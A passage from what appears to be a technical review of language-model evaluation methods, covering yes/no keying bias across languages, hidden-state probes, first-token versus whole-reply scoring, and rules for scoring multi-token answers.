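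The questions varied in form, for example "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". The required answer also varied. It could be a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". Every question came in two opposite versions, so a model asked whether an act was wrong was also asked whether it was right.

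Let $q_p$ be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question names "wrong", and $q_{np}$ the share that call it wrong when the question names "right". The story's score $s$ and the keying bias $b$ are

$$s = \frac{q_p + q_{np}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_p - q_{np}}{2}$$

A model that answers "Yes, it was wrong" 60% of the time and "No, it was not right" 82% of the time has a score of 0.71 and a bias $b$ of −0.11. A negative $b$ means the model is biased towards answering "no".

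Huang and colleagues classified each reply in two ways. The first was a fixed rule based only on the opening word, in which yes (including *doch* and *si*) counted as affirming the term in the question. For the second, Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted, with instructions to ignore the opening word. Both classifications use the same text, so any difference between them comes from how the reply was read, not from the model giving a different answer.

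| Replies that had to start with yes or no | Plain question | Negative interrogative |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between story scores from the opening word and from the sentence | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Average difference between the two scores | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Replies in which opening word and sentence conflict | 3.3% | 31.3% |
| Conflicts in which stricter judges side with the sentence | 48–49% | 93–96% |

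The last row comes from an audit by three judge configurations set to reason at length. The audit suggests that the original judge was wrong about half of the conflicts it reported for plain questions. If so, the opening word would misrepresent the sentence in under 2% of replies to plain questions and about 29% of replies to negative ones.

The sentences themselves barely changed. After a negative interrogative, scores from sentences that had to open with yes or no correlated at 0.94 with those from free sentences. Letter scores after negative interrogatives correlated at 0.95 with those after plain questions. Huang and colleagues also compared the stories' scores with published wrongness ratings by English speakers. The average correlation for free sentences was 0.63 with both plain questions and negative interrogatives, while for opening words it fell from 0.60 with plain questions to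 0.25 with negative interrogatives.

Asking each question in both keyings does not correct this error. If a model always answers in the truth-based way, the fixed rule turns every share into its opposite, and the score becomes

$$s' = \frac{(1 - q_p) + (1 - q_{np})}{2} = 1 - s$$

A model that condemns an act 90% of the time then appears to condemn it 10% of the time. For some combinations of model and language, the correlation between opening word and full sentence was negative, so the opening words ranked the stories in roughly the reverse of the order from the full sentences.

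Several studies of acquiescence in language models, including Braun's, have used negated-agreement questions of this kind. According to Huang and colleagues, these studies mention the ambiguity but do not resolve it.

### Differences between constructions and languages

The results show that an evaluator cannot fix the problem with one rule per language, such as reversing every Japanese yes. Huang and colleagues computed a polarity share, the fraction of replies whose opening word fits the sentence in the polarity-based way. The table gives the average over the eight models.

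| English example | English | French | German | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.41 | – |
| "Do you not agree?" | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

English has the lowest share of polarity-based answers to "Do you not agree?" of the six languages, although linguists class it as a polarity-based language. The models answer "Don't you think it was wrong?" in the polarity-based way 80% of the time in Japanese, so reversing the Japanese answers would make four in five of them wrong. This is probably because "Don't you think...?", unlike "Do you not agree?", hints that the speaker expects agreement, so a model can treat it much like a positive question.

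The shares also vary by model, from 0.01 to 0.50 on the English "Do you not agree?" questions and from 0.24 to 0.87 on the German ones. For the Japanese question "Do you not oppose?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly give polarity-based answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly give truth-based ones. An evaluator would therefore need a separate rule for each combination of model, language and construction.

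A share near 0.5 is hard to interpret because the model may switch between the two systems, or it may open every reply with "No" and give its verdict in the rest of the sentence. "No, I don't agree" counts as polarity-based and "No, I do agree" as truth-based, so a model that always opened with "No" and agreed half the time would score 0.5.

The comparison between languages is also less exact than it looks in the table. The Chinese version of the last row includes *nandao*, an adverb that makes a question rhetorical. No native speaker reviewed the Korean or French material. Native readers checked 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese and agreed with the judge on 95.5% of them.

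### The pull towards "no"

On plain questions, where the opening word is a good guide to the sentence, the keying bias averages −0.11 and is negative for all 48 combinations of model and language. Model averages range from −0.05 for the two GPT-6 models to −0.19 for Qwen. But 56% of the variation is specific to particular combinations of model and language, so neither the model nor the language alone accounts well for the tendency to answer "no".

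Huang's single-author test of English moral dilemmas did not divide $b$ by two, so its scale is twice as large as the one used here. On that scale the average would be −0.22, much closer to zero than Claude Sonnet 4.5's −0.91. Four of the five older models in Braun's English data leaned towards "Yes" on a similar measure, so language models do not always lean towards "no".

Part of the pull toward "No" may reflect honest answers rather than bias. Huang and colleagues found it strongest for the acceptable stories and weakest for the violations. An acceptable act is often neither wrong nor particularly right, and a person can neither oppose nor support it. Someone who thinks so could honestly answer "No" to both keyings, and the formula would record a preference for the word. If such a preference mattered most when the model was undecided, the pull should have been strongest for the contested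 stories, which fall in between. Adding a pair of exact opposites, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", would show how much of the −0.11 remains.

With negative interrogatives, the average shrinks to −0.04, but only because positive and negative values cancel. The sign changes in 19 of the 48 combinations, as we would expect if the rule records many answers as their opposites.

Answering with letters avoids the problem of what "yes" means, but it introduces smaller biases. On plain questions, the models favoured the second statement listed (+0.05) and the statement that repeated the question's own term (+0.08, and +0.20 for Mistral). Swapping the order of the statements corrects only the first bias, and correcting the second requires both keyings.

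### Whether the judgment survives translation

Since the meaning of yes varies so much, models may also hold different opinions in different languages, but Huang and colleagues found that the choice of model matters more than the choice of language. When models answered plain questions with letters, one model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average and differed by 0.10 per story. The scores of two models in the same language correlated at 0.81 and differed by 0.15.

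These correlations are high partly because every model condemns the violations and accepts the harmless acts. Huang and colleagues subtracted each language's average score for each story, then looked for the closest match to each combination of model and language. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with about 5 expected by chance. With free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases. Most of the free-sentence scores were at one extreme or the other, so they may vary too little to tell the models apart.

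In an earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) translated questions on more than 300 topics between English, Chinese, German and Japanese and also found that large models gave relatively consistent answers. They read the answers from the probabilities of option letters. These letters were the same in every language, so the result does not show that models would have been as consistent when answering with the words for yes and no. The data may contain a keying error. "Yes" expresses support in 65% of the questions on American topics in the English, German and Japanese versions, but in 35% in the Chinese version, exactly the complement. If that is more than a misprint, it would have made the models look less consistent than they were.

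### What hidden states add

The sentence shows what a model means by "yes". A linear probe might show this without a sentence, but only if it detects the model's judgment rather than the word the model is about to produce. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with English instructions in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed the instruction so that the same judgment required the opposite word. In one version "No" meant correct, which is similar to truth-based answering after a negative question.

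They trained a simple linear readout on the ordinary question and applied it to the changed ones. Then they tried to remove the part of the readout that depends on how the model has to answer:

1. Take the same input under two instructions and subtract one hidden state from the other. The input is the same, so the difference reflects the instruction.
2. Repeat this for many inputs and find the few directions along which the differences mostly lie (typically eight). Collect them in a matrix $E$.
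3. Remove these directions from the readout's own direction $w$, which gives $(I - EE^\top)w$.

The table shows the AUC on instructions that played no part in finding $E$, averaged over 14 combinations of model and question set.

| Instruction | Original readout | Readout refitted to the instruction | Readout without the directions in $E$ | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asks whether the answer is incorrect | 0.650 | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.665 |
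| Correct answers get "0" | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.769 |
| Correct answers get "False" | 0.665 | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.593 |
| Correct answers get "No" | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.617 |

On the ordinary question, the original readout scored 0.815. A refitted readout scored almost as high under every instruction, so the information is still present when the model's answers get worse. The original readout fails because it had partly learned to predict the next word. But when only the answer symbols changed, such as from Yes/No to A/B, and their meanings were not reversed, the original readout scored within 0.009 of a refitted one on average.

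Jang and colleagues addressed much of what was missing from Ding and Zhang's comparison of four answer wordings by using several models, refitting the readout for each instruction and measuring AUC. The difference between the refitted readout and the model's own answer is 0.04 when "0" means correct and 0.21 when "False" does, so the gap clearly depends on the answer vocabulary when the mapping is unnatural. It is unknown whether the same holds for a Japanese *hai*. A probe trained on plain questions could well misread the hidden state after a negative question, even if the model's judgment were intact.

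The direct evidence on language is thin. One of the five question templates that Ding and Zhang tried on Qwen2.5 7B was in Chinese.

| Template | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.963 | 0.625 | +0.338 |
| Chinese | 0.975 | 0.713 | +0.262 |

The gap is smaller in Chinese because the model's answers are better, while the probe hardly changes. This comparison is probably cleaner than the main experiment, because the answers and the probe seem to cover the same 160 questions. One of the other templates has an answer accuracy of 0.619, which is possible on 160 questions but not on 80. The model gave 14 more right answers with the Chinese template than with the original. That difference would be significant at the 5% level if 40 answers changed between templates (27 improved and 13 got worse), but not if 50 did. Other English templates had gaps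 of up to 0.456, so the difference between English and Chinese is no larger than differences within English.

The probes also transferred poorly between languages. A probe trained on the original English template scored 0.688 on the Chinese one, and a probe trained on the Chinese template scored 0.550 on the original. Transfer between two English templates was sometimes as poor, ranging from 0.500 to 0.956, but it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.60 when one of the two was Chinese. Changing the language seems to reduce transfer more than changing the wording alone, though with only one Chinese template, the difference could be due to its particular phrasing. Ding and Zhang tested the Chinese answer words *shi* and *fou* separately but did not train a probe on them.

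Other probes transfer between languages much better. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model's own answer is right. The probe takes a weighted average of all layers as input. The paper trained it on French questions and applied it to five other languages without further training. The table gives the probe's AUC for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer.

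| Question set | French | Spanish | Russian | Polish | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions, without options) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On MKQA, a probe trained on Japanese scored 0.87 in Japanese, so the French probe missed much of the signal available in that language. In Spanish and Russian, the French probe did about as well as probes trained on those languages.

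This is compatible with the poor transfer in Ding and Zhang's experiment because the two probes predict different things. Kyriakou and colleagues' probe predicts whether an open answer, such as a name or a date, will be correct. A general sign that the question is unfamiliar to the model would be enough for that, and such a sign could look similar in any language. Ding and Zhang's probe has to identify which of two opposite answers the text supports. Kyriakou and colleagues also had thousands of questions in each language, while Ding and Zhang had 160.

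*MultiHaluDet* (2026) likewise uses hidden states to detect wrong answers, on English questions and their French, Bangla and Amharic translations. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of transfer from a harder case, in which two languages alternate within one input. A probe may work in Hindi and in English but fail on a sentence that mixes them. Forced-choice questions can also mix languages, as when a Hindi question ends with "Answer True or False".

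### Asking a model to check its answer in another language

Such mixed prompts are common when a model judges its own work. In a method called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the instruction to check it, which usually change together. They tested all 216 combinations of six languages on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

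They kept "True" and "False" in English throughout, took the highest-scoring spelling of each word and renormalised over the two.

To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the share of right answers $\bar y_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model were 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its calibration error would be 0.30.

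Changing only the language of the checking instruction moved the calibration error by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest error on all three question sets, and either Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. Accuracy could not change because the model had already written the answer. The AUC varied by at most 0.02, so the instruction's language mainly shifted overall confidence and had little effect on how answers ranked by confidence. Changing the answer words had a similar effect in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

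An effect of 0.04 is small next to the models' overall calibration error of 0.27 to 0.37, but averages can hide large changes on single items. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. If the model had been forced to choose between "True" and "False", its answer would have changed with the language of the instruction. Neither the calibration error nor the AUC measures how often this happens.

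Yeom and colleagues also found that some apparent effects of language come from faults in the test. Reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English exam questions but in up to 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi, where some fractions had turned into dates. An automatic judge underestimated the difference in accuracy between English and Hindi questions, putting it at 0.038, while matching the chosen option letters gave 0.198.

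### Separating the languages and the number of tokens

A translated forced-choice question changes the language of the question, the language of the answer words and often the number of tokens in those words. To separate the three, researchers could cross them in one experiment:

- the question in English or Chinese
- the answer words in English or Chinese
- answer words of one token or of several

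English and Chinese are a practical pair because their words for "true" and "false" are usually single tokens. Yeom and colleagues found that "True" and "False" are single tokens in all ten of their models' tokenizers, and that the direct Chinese equivalents are single tokens in nine. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, nearly every tokenizer splits at least one word of the pair, so those languages would lack a single-token version of the answers. For the longer answers, researchers would need several pairs of synonyms in each language, because a longer word also differs from a shorter one in tone and frequency.

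Let $Q$ be +1 for an English question and −1 for a Chinese one, $A$ the same for the answer words, and $T$ be +1 for one token and −1 for several. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, averages over all eight versions give four differences in accuracy:

$$\text{question} = 2E[Qc], \quad \text{words} = 2E[Ac], \quad \text{tokens} = 2E[Tc], \quad \text{match} = 2E[QAc]$$

The match term compares prompts in one language with mixed prompts. Without it, a model that only tends to avoid switching languages could seem bad at Chinese answer words. Using both keyings and both option orders would bring the total to 32 prompts per question, and native speakers would have to check the translations. Negative questions should be left out, or the researchers would also have to read whole sentences.

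As a further test, the researchers would train a probe on English questions with English answer words, then change the language of only the questions or only the answer words. If the probe failed only when the questions changed, the model would be representing the verdict differently in the two languages. If it failed only when the answer words changed, the probe had probably learned to predict the word, as Jang and colleagues' original readout had.

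Several experiments have covered part of this design.

| Work | What varied | What stayed fixed or was not separated |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's single-author test | Answer labels in English, German, French and Chinese | Questions in English |
| Yeom and colleagues | Languages of question, response and checking instruction | "True" and "False" in English, one token each |
| Huang and colleagues | Questions in six languages | Answer words in the question's language |
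| Ding and Zhang | One Chinese template and, separately, one Chinese answer pair | One model, with no crossing of the two |

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studies a related case, in which models judge which of two answers is better. It compares how sensitive the models are to the language of the question and to the language of the answers. It also has them choose between an English answer and one in another language. There, the language is that of the content being judged, not of the words the model uses to give its verdict.

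Huang and colleagues already collected some of the missing data. They also ran prompts in Chinese, German and Japanese that told the model to open its reply with an English "yes" or "no", but left these replies out of their analysis. The same questions without that instruction got replies that open with *shi*, *ja* or *hai*. Comparing the two sets would show how the language of the answer word affects the answer when the question's language stays the same.

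## Reading the first token or the whole reply

First-token scoring can record a different answer from the one the model writes, even when the question is plain and the answers are letters. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the least common multiple of 4 and 10, with the options A (14), B (20), C (40) and D (60). The model's reply opens with "Sure!" and wrongly chooses C. Suppose the model had given "Sure" a 90% probability of being the first token, B 4% and C 3% (these figures are invented). First-token scoring would ignore "Sure", compare the probabilities of the letters and record B, so the evaluator would mark the model right even though its written answer was wrong.

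Scoring a reply can go wrong in other ways too. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out that "A" may be an article, as in "A possible answer could be C". If a model refuses to answer, the letters still have probabilities, so first-token scoring reports a choice that the model never makes. A model may also open with B and then calculate 40, which leaves two answers in one reply.

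### How often the two readings disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two readings in six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They took the most probable option letter as the first-token answer and trained a classifier to find the choice in the written reply. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the readings differed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B, even though the prompt asked for a single letter.

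*Look at the Text* tests four models on MMLU and also measures how consistent each way of reading the answer is when the options are reordered. For each question, it computes the entropy of the answers across orderings. An entropy of 0 means the answer never changes, and 1 means the answers are split evenly between two options.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written reply |
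|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The written replies were steadier than the first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates, and equally steady for Mistral. The mismatch rates for Llama 2 and Mistral are the same as those in *My Answer is C*, so only the Gemma figure is new evidence of mismatch. Mistral's accuracy differs by only 0.4 points between the two readings, but the readings give different answers on a tenth of the questions.

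On the survey questions, the written replies were at least as steady as the first tokens in five of the six models. Some of that steadiness may come from refusals, because a model that refuses a question in every ordering has an entropy of zero. The MMLU results are better evidence, since refusals there should be rarer.

Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space, which made it the second. Reading those tokens made the answers only slightly more consistent, so the letter's position was not the main cause of the inconsistency.

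### Newer models

All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and nobody appears to have published comparable mismatch rates for the leading models of 2026. But newer models still have habitual openings. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B puts far more of its probability on a single opening token than the base version does. In replies to mathematics questions, the first token is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To". When Kim and No forced Qwen2.5 7B to open with its 20th most probable token instead of its first, its accuracy on school arithmetic fell only from 87.69% to 85.41%. The first token of such a reply is therefore very weak evidence of what the answer will be.

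Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring rule. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, six tests, each in 12 prompt templates. They scored the four open models' multiple-choice answers both by the probabilities of the options and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash compare the written reply with the correct answer.

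On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when scored with probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Using the judge instead of probabilities also raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so a judge doesn't always give a stable ranking.

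Besides the scoring rule, the comparison changes whether the model writes a reply. An evaluator can read option probabilities before the model writes anything, but the judge needs a written reply, and the model may work out its answer while writing it.

The human check by Hua and colleagues weakens the conclusion that wording hardly matters. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and 27% of the questions over all six tests. Hua and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but a model whose correctness depends on the template for a quarter of the questions is not very consistent. Its average stays stable because gains and losses cancel out. Hua and colleagues have shown that a poor scoring rule can greatly exaggerate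 sensitivity to wording, but some sensitivity remains.

### Getting the model to start with its answer

The simplest remedy is to ask for a one-word or one-letter reply, which measures the model's immediate answer if the model complies. Llama 2 7B often did not, as its mismatch rate on MMLU shows. Cappelletti and colleagues added such an instruction to the prompts for eight open models. On MMLU, this raised Gemma 2 9B's first-token accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, it lowered six models' accuracy by 11.5 to 29.9 points, probably because it changed how they used the letters rather than how much science they knew.

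Including a sample answer in the model's prompt can also skew its choice. When the prompt in *My Answer is C* included a format example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time. Its written replies were spread more evenly.

An evaluator can also prefill the reply, which means writing its opening and letting the model continue. Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter on MMLU, and how accurate the models were when only the option letters were considered.

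| Model | Valid letter, no prefill | Valid letter, prefill | Letters-only accuracy, no prefill | Letters-only accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling solved the problem for Llama 3.1, but Phi-4 still gave some other token the highest probability on most questions. On a test of moral decisions, prefilling lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

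The table also contains evidence in favour of first-token scoring. Without a prefill, Phi-4's most probable token was rarely a letter, but the most probable letter was the correct one 76.4% of the time, so the letter probabilities clearly contain information about the answer. A comparison of accuracies can't show whether they match the answer that Phi-4 would have written.

A prefilled reply shows how the model continues a sentence that it did not write. If the prefilled text ends in "my answer is", the model also has no chance to reason before it answers. Kim and No's forced openings did little harm to accuracy, but the model could still work through the problem after them.

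The evaluator can instead block every token except the candidates. If the answers are single tokens and the model always takes the most probable one, the result is identical to first-token scoring. Blocking tokens this way measures which candidate the model prefers, even if all of them are unlikely. In the example at the start, it would produce B. Every output is a readable answer, so the evaluator can't tell from the output when the model would have refused or said something else. The method also fails when a model has lost the ability to use letters, as happened to Wigbels and colleagues' versions of Qwen3 after training on plain text.

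Habitual openings also make the limited access to hosted models a bigger problem. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's interface returned at most the five most probable tokens. If openings such as "Sure" take up those places, some of the answer letters will be missing.

### Having a second program read the reply

Reading the whole reply captures what a user would see, but it requires a way to extract the answer. Simple rules can be inaccurate. In *My Answer is C*, string matching identified the correct choice in 55% of replies, whereas a classifier trained on about 1,000 labelled replies reached 99%. Rules can work when they suit the task. For a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and it ranked the models about as consistently as the judge did.

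A rule that is too strict can also distort the results, because the replies it rejects are not a random sample. Huang originally failed to read 2,400 yes/no answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, all but one of them because the model had put the answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the markers. The rule read 78% of the answers when the question used "approve" and listed yes first, but only 44% when it used "oppose" and listed no first. Including the rejected answers reduced the model's estimated bias towards the word "no" from −0.16 to −0.11.

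In Huang's free-text test, the models stated in their own words what they would do in each moral dilemma. Two judge models from different families recorded whether each reply clearly committed to a course of action and, if so, which one. Of 23,035 replies from 21 model configurations, 97.5% committed to a course according to both judges. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed, not which course it chose.

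The stances recorded this way also matched those from Huang's rating scales (median correlation 0.87) and those from the crossed yes/no questions equally well. Nearly every model committed to a stance on these dilemmas without being forced to, so the forced choice was unnecessary. It is uncertain how far this extends to other questions. One of the judge families shares a provider with several tested models, and Huang did the only human check.

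Model judges are less reliable on harder tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; described below) used GPT-5-mini to classify faulty arguments by whether they contained false premises and whether the conclusion followed. When the judge was run again on 200 arguments, it classified only 81.5% of them the same way. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with experts marking mathematical solutions, and found the judges too generous when a solution looked plausible. In two of its examples, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a mark.

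These results concern grading, whereas Huang's judges only had to record a decision. For the question about 4 and 10, a judge asked to transcribe the reply should record C, and the evaluator can then mark it wrong. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which combines the two steps and makes it harder to tell whether the judge misread the reply or marked it leniently.

### When the model declines to choose

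Most ways of forcing a choice turn a refusal or an "I don't know" into an answer. In *My Answer is C*, Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions. It also refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written replies scored nothing there, while its letter probabilities still produced a score. Letter probabilities may be the better guide to what the model could answer, but they predict its actual replies poorly.

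A refusal can also be the right response to a question that has no good option. *Look at the Text* therefore uses separate labels for "I do not know", "no correct answer" and refusals. Huang likewise counts uncommitted replies, 1 to 2% of the total, separately instead of assigning them to one of the two courses.

How an evaluator counts abstentions can change a model's score. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 60% over all questions and 75% over those it answered. First-token scoring would record a guess for each of the other 20 questions, so the results would not show that the model had abstained.

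### Where to look when a model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, its hidden state at the end of the prompt differs from its hidden state just before the answer. Ding and Zhang's main experiment measures the model only at the end of the prompt, where it must choose between Yes and No immediately.

Cox and colleagues tested how much that early state reveals about an answer that comes after reasoning. They gave five instruction-tuned models four kinds of two-option questions, with prompts that ended in "Let's think step by step:". They saved the hidden state at the colon and calculated

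$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ is the average state for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ is the average for those it answered with no. They then scored new questions by how closely their hidden states aligned with $w$. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Questions | AUC for the model's final answer | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
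|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75.2% | 87.0% |
| Social norms | 0.998 | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Sports | 0.961 | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 78.4% | 88.6% |

For three of the four tasks, the model's state before the reasoning almost determined the answer after it. In all five models, prediction was weakest for logical deduction (AUC between 0.688 and 0.878), probably because the model works out more of the answer as it writes.

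In the anachronism result, the early hidden state predicts final answers that are 12 points more accurate than the direct ones. Much of that difference may come from the prompt rather than from another gap between hidden state and output, because the direct answers were collected with a different prompt. When Cox and colleagues kept the original prompt and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, only 6% of a sample of correct answers changed.

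A model's answer can change during its reasoning even if it was predictable beforehand. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a version containing a mistake, Qwen2.5 7B changed 78% of its correct answers. In GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to reason at length, the model's state before reasoning was much less predictive of the final answer on every task except anachronisms.

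*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) transferred hidden states from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of the transferred states produced the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen2.5 7B. The useful information is present at some points in the reasoning but absent, or at least not transferable, at most others. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trained a probe on hidden states to tell, after each sentence, whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final one.

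*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a signal within the first few reasoning tokens that predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. Cox and colleagues' probe instead predicts which answer the model will give. Neither probe can replace the one in the readout-output gap, which has to identify the correct answer itself.

For a reasoning model, an evaluator would need to measure two separate gaps. The first is between a probe at the end of the prompt and the answer the model gives when it must reply immediately. The second is between a probe just before the final answer and the answer the model gives after reasoning. Mixing the two would be misleading. If a model needs its reasoning to solve a problem, an early probe will do worse than the final answer, and Δ will be negative even if the output expresses everything in the hidden state.

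One difficulty with the second gap is that the model has often written out its conclusion before it reaches its final answer, so a probe at the final answer may simply detect what the text already states. A classifier given only the written reasoning would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from that text.

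## Scoring answers of more than one token

First-token scoring works only if the answers begin with different tokens. One of the label pairs that Huang used in place of yes and no was "I do" and "I do not", which both begin with "I". In SST-5, a test where a model rates the tone of film reviews, "very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very". To score such answers without having the model write a reply, an evaluator has to combine the probabilities of several tokens, and the usual methods can give different answers the highest score even when the probabilities are the same.

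### One example under six rules

Suppose a model can give answer A or answer B. Answer A is one token with probability 0.30. Answer B has two tokens. The first has probability 0.40, and the second has probability 0.60 given the first. Below, $x$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of an answer $y$.

**First token.** The evaluator compares $p(t_1 \mid x)$ for each answer, here 0.30 and 0.40, and records B.

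**Product.** The probability of writing the whole answer is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

For B this is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, so A wins.

**Geometric mean.** To stop extra tokens from counting against an answer, the evaluator takes the $n$-th root:

$$G(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

Taking the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities leaves A at 0.30 and raises B to √0.24 = 0.49, so B scores higher. This is the standard form of length normalisation. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities puts the answers in the same order.

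**Division by a content-free prior.** The evaluator replaces the question with an empty or neutral input $x_0$, calculates the same score again, and divides:

$$\frac{G(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x_0)}$$

If the priors are 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B, the results are 1.50 and 0.82, so A scores higher. B had scored well only because the model tends to write B whatever the question.

**Domain-conditional PMI.** Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, introduced a version without length normalisation. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more likely the answer becomes once the model has seen the question:

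$$\mathrm{PMI}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short string that fits the task, usually the end of the prompt, such as "because" when the answers are causes. If the priors are the same as before, B's prior as a product is 0.60² = 0.36. The scores are log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for A and log(0.24/0.36) = −0.41 for B, so A again scores higher.

**Summing over spellings.** The evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the strings $s$ that count as the same answer:

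$$P_{\text{sum}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{s \in S(y)} P(s \mid x)$$

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) adds the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same two strings with a space in front. If a lower-case spelling of B has a probability of 0.08, including it brings B's total to 0.32, which is higher than A's.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
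|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.24 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.49 | B |
| Geometric mean divided by prior | 1.50 | 0.82 | A |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 0.41 | −0.41 | A |
| Product, summed over spellings | 0.30 | 0.32 | B |

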